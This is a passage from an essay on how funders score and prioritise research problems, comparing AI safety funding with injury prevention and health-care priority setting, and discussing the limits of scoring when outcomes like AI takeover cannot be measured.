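The funders consider feasibility at this stage. A university team probably couldn't build the monitor without a company's permission to read its users' conversations. The first funder might have rejected the idea if it had considered this at the beginning. Because it already finds the monitor attractive, it has a reason to ask the company for access, or to ask the team for a version that stores less personal information. The repair tool needs software maintainers who have time to check its patches, and the funder could pay for that time.

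### How much each method needs to know

One informed person can give three scores to a dozen problems in an afternoon. The result is a useful rough guide for a student, but it depends heavily on the scorer's views and on how they divide the field. Runyan's method takes longer because planners have to find out what the affected people want and collect evidence about each option. Asking the people affected is especially valuable for AI, where much research focuses on the model and little on the people at risk.

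Injury prevention researchers have outcome data, which neither scoring method can supply. They can count deaths and compare people who had a seat belt or an airbag with people who didn't. Early estimates can still be badly wrong, as they were for energy-absorbing steering columns, but later data can correct them. There is no such data for an AI takeover, because one hasn't happened. If a project aims to reduce that risk from 2% to 1.9%, researchers probably won't be able to tell from later events whether it succeeded.

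The contrast is smaller for other AI harms. Researchers can measure how many attacks a security tool stops, or whether users who give up AI assistants become less lonely. For harms that have not happened, they can use substitutes, such as the flaws that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested hiding in models. A test using these flaws can rank two detectors fairly well. To rank detection against another area of research, a funder also has to judge how closely the flaws resemble the dangerous behaviour of future models.

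People who work in injury prevention don't always use their data to set priorities, either. *Strategies to reduce road traffic injuries among motorcyclists in Dezful, Iran* describes a 2017 meeting at which 18 people from local organizations scored proposed solutions from 1 to 5, based on their own views and experience. They scored each solution on priority, importance, changeability, cost-effectiveness and applicability, among other things, and the researchers added up the scores. The totals were meant to show which solutions deserved priority, so including a score for "priority" let people's existing preferences back in. The police and medical staff at the meeting knew the local roads well, and their judgement may have been good, but the totals still summarize opinions rather than measurements.

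### Is scoring better than unstated judgement?

Funders have to choose what to fund whether or not they write down any scores, so one can reasonably argue that even crude scoring is better than choosing for reasons nobody can see. Whether scoring leads to better choices is a factual question, and health planning is a natural place to look for evidence because planners there have often used explicit criteria.

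*‘Real-world’ health care priority setting using explicit decision criteria*, a systematic review, found 72 criteria in use. Effectiveness was the most common, appearing in 21 of the exercises or reports reviewed, followed by affordability in 16 and equity in 14. Quality of evidence appeared in only ten. Some criteria overlapped. For instance, the review notes that "poverty reduction" and "age/risk of target group" could both count as equity. A planner who scored these two and equity separately could give equity three times the intended weight.

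The variety shows that people find explicit criteria usable in many settings. It isn't evidence that the criteria helped patients, because that would require a comparison with similar decisions made without them.

There is better support for the more limited claim that written scores let people find and correct mistakes. Readers can see that the 2021 table was right about the tractability of defensive cybersecurity, and comparing it with the 2022 table shows that Hendrycks soon became less optimistic about anomaly detection. If both topics had simply been called "promising," those judgments would have been much harder to check. Critch also predicted how neglected each area would be in 2030. He expected interpretability's neglect score to fall from 6 to 2, a forecast that other researchers can compare with what happens.

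Written scores can also do harm if people trust them too much. A funder who sees 18 beside one problem and 12 beside another may think the first is worth 50% more, though the levels don't support that conclusion. Publishing the reasons for each score and checking whether the ranking changes under different weights would reduce this danger with little extra work.

A funder could test the larger claim by giving the same 40 proposals to two similar panels, asking only one of them to score importance, neglectedness and tractability, and funding the top choices of both. Three years later, reviewers who didn't know which panel had picked each project could judge the results. The trial could show which panel had picked more projects that produced working methods, and whether AI developers or the public had used those methods, but not whether either panel had reduced the risk of extinction.
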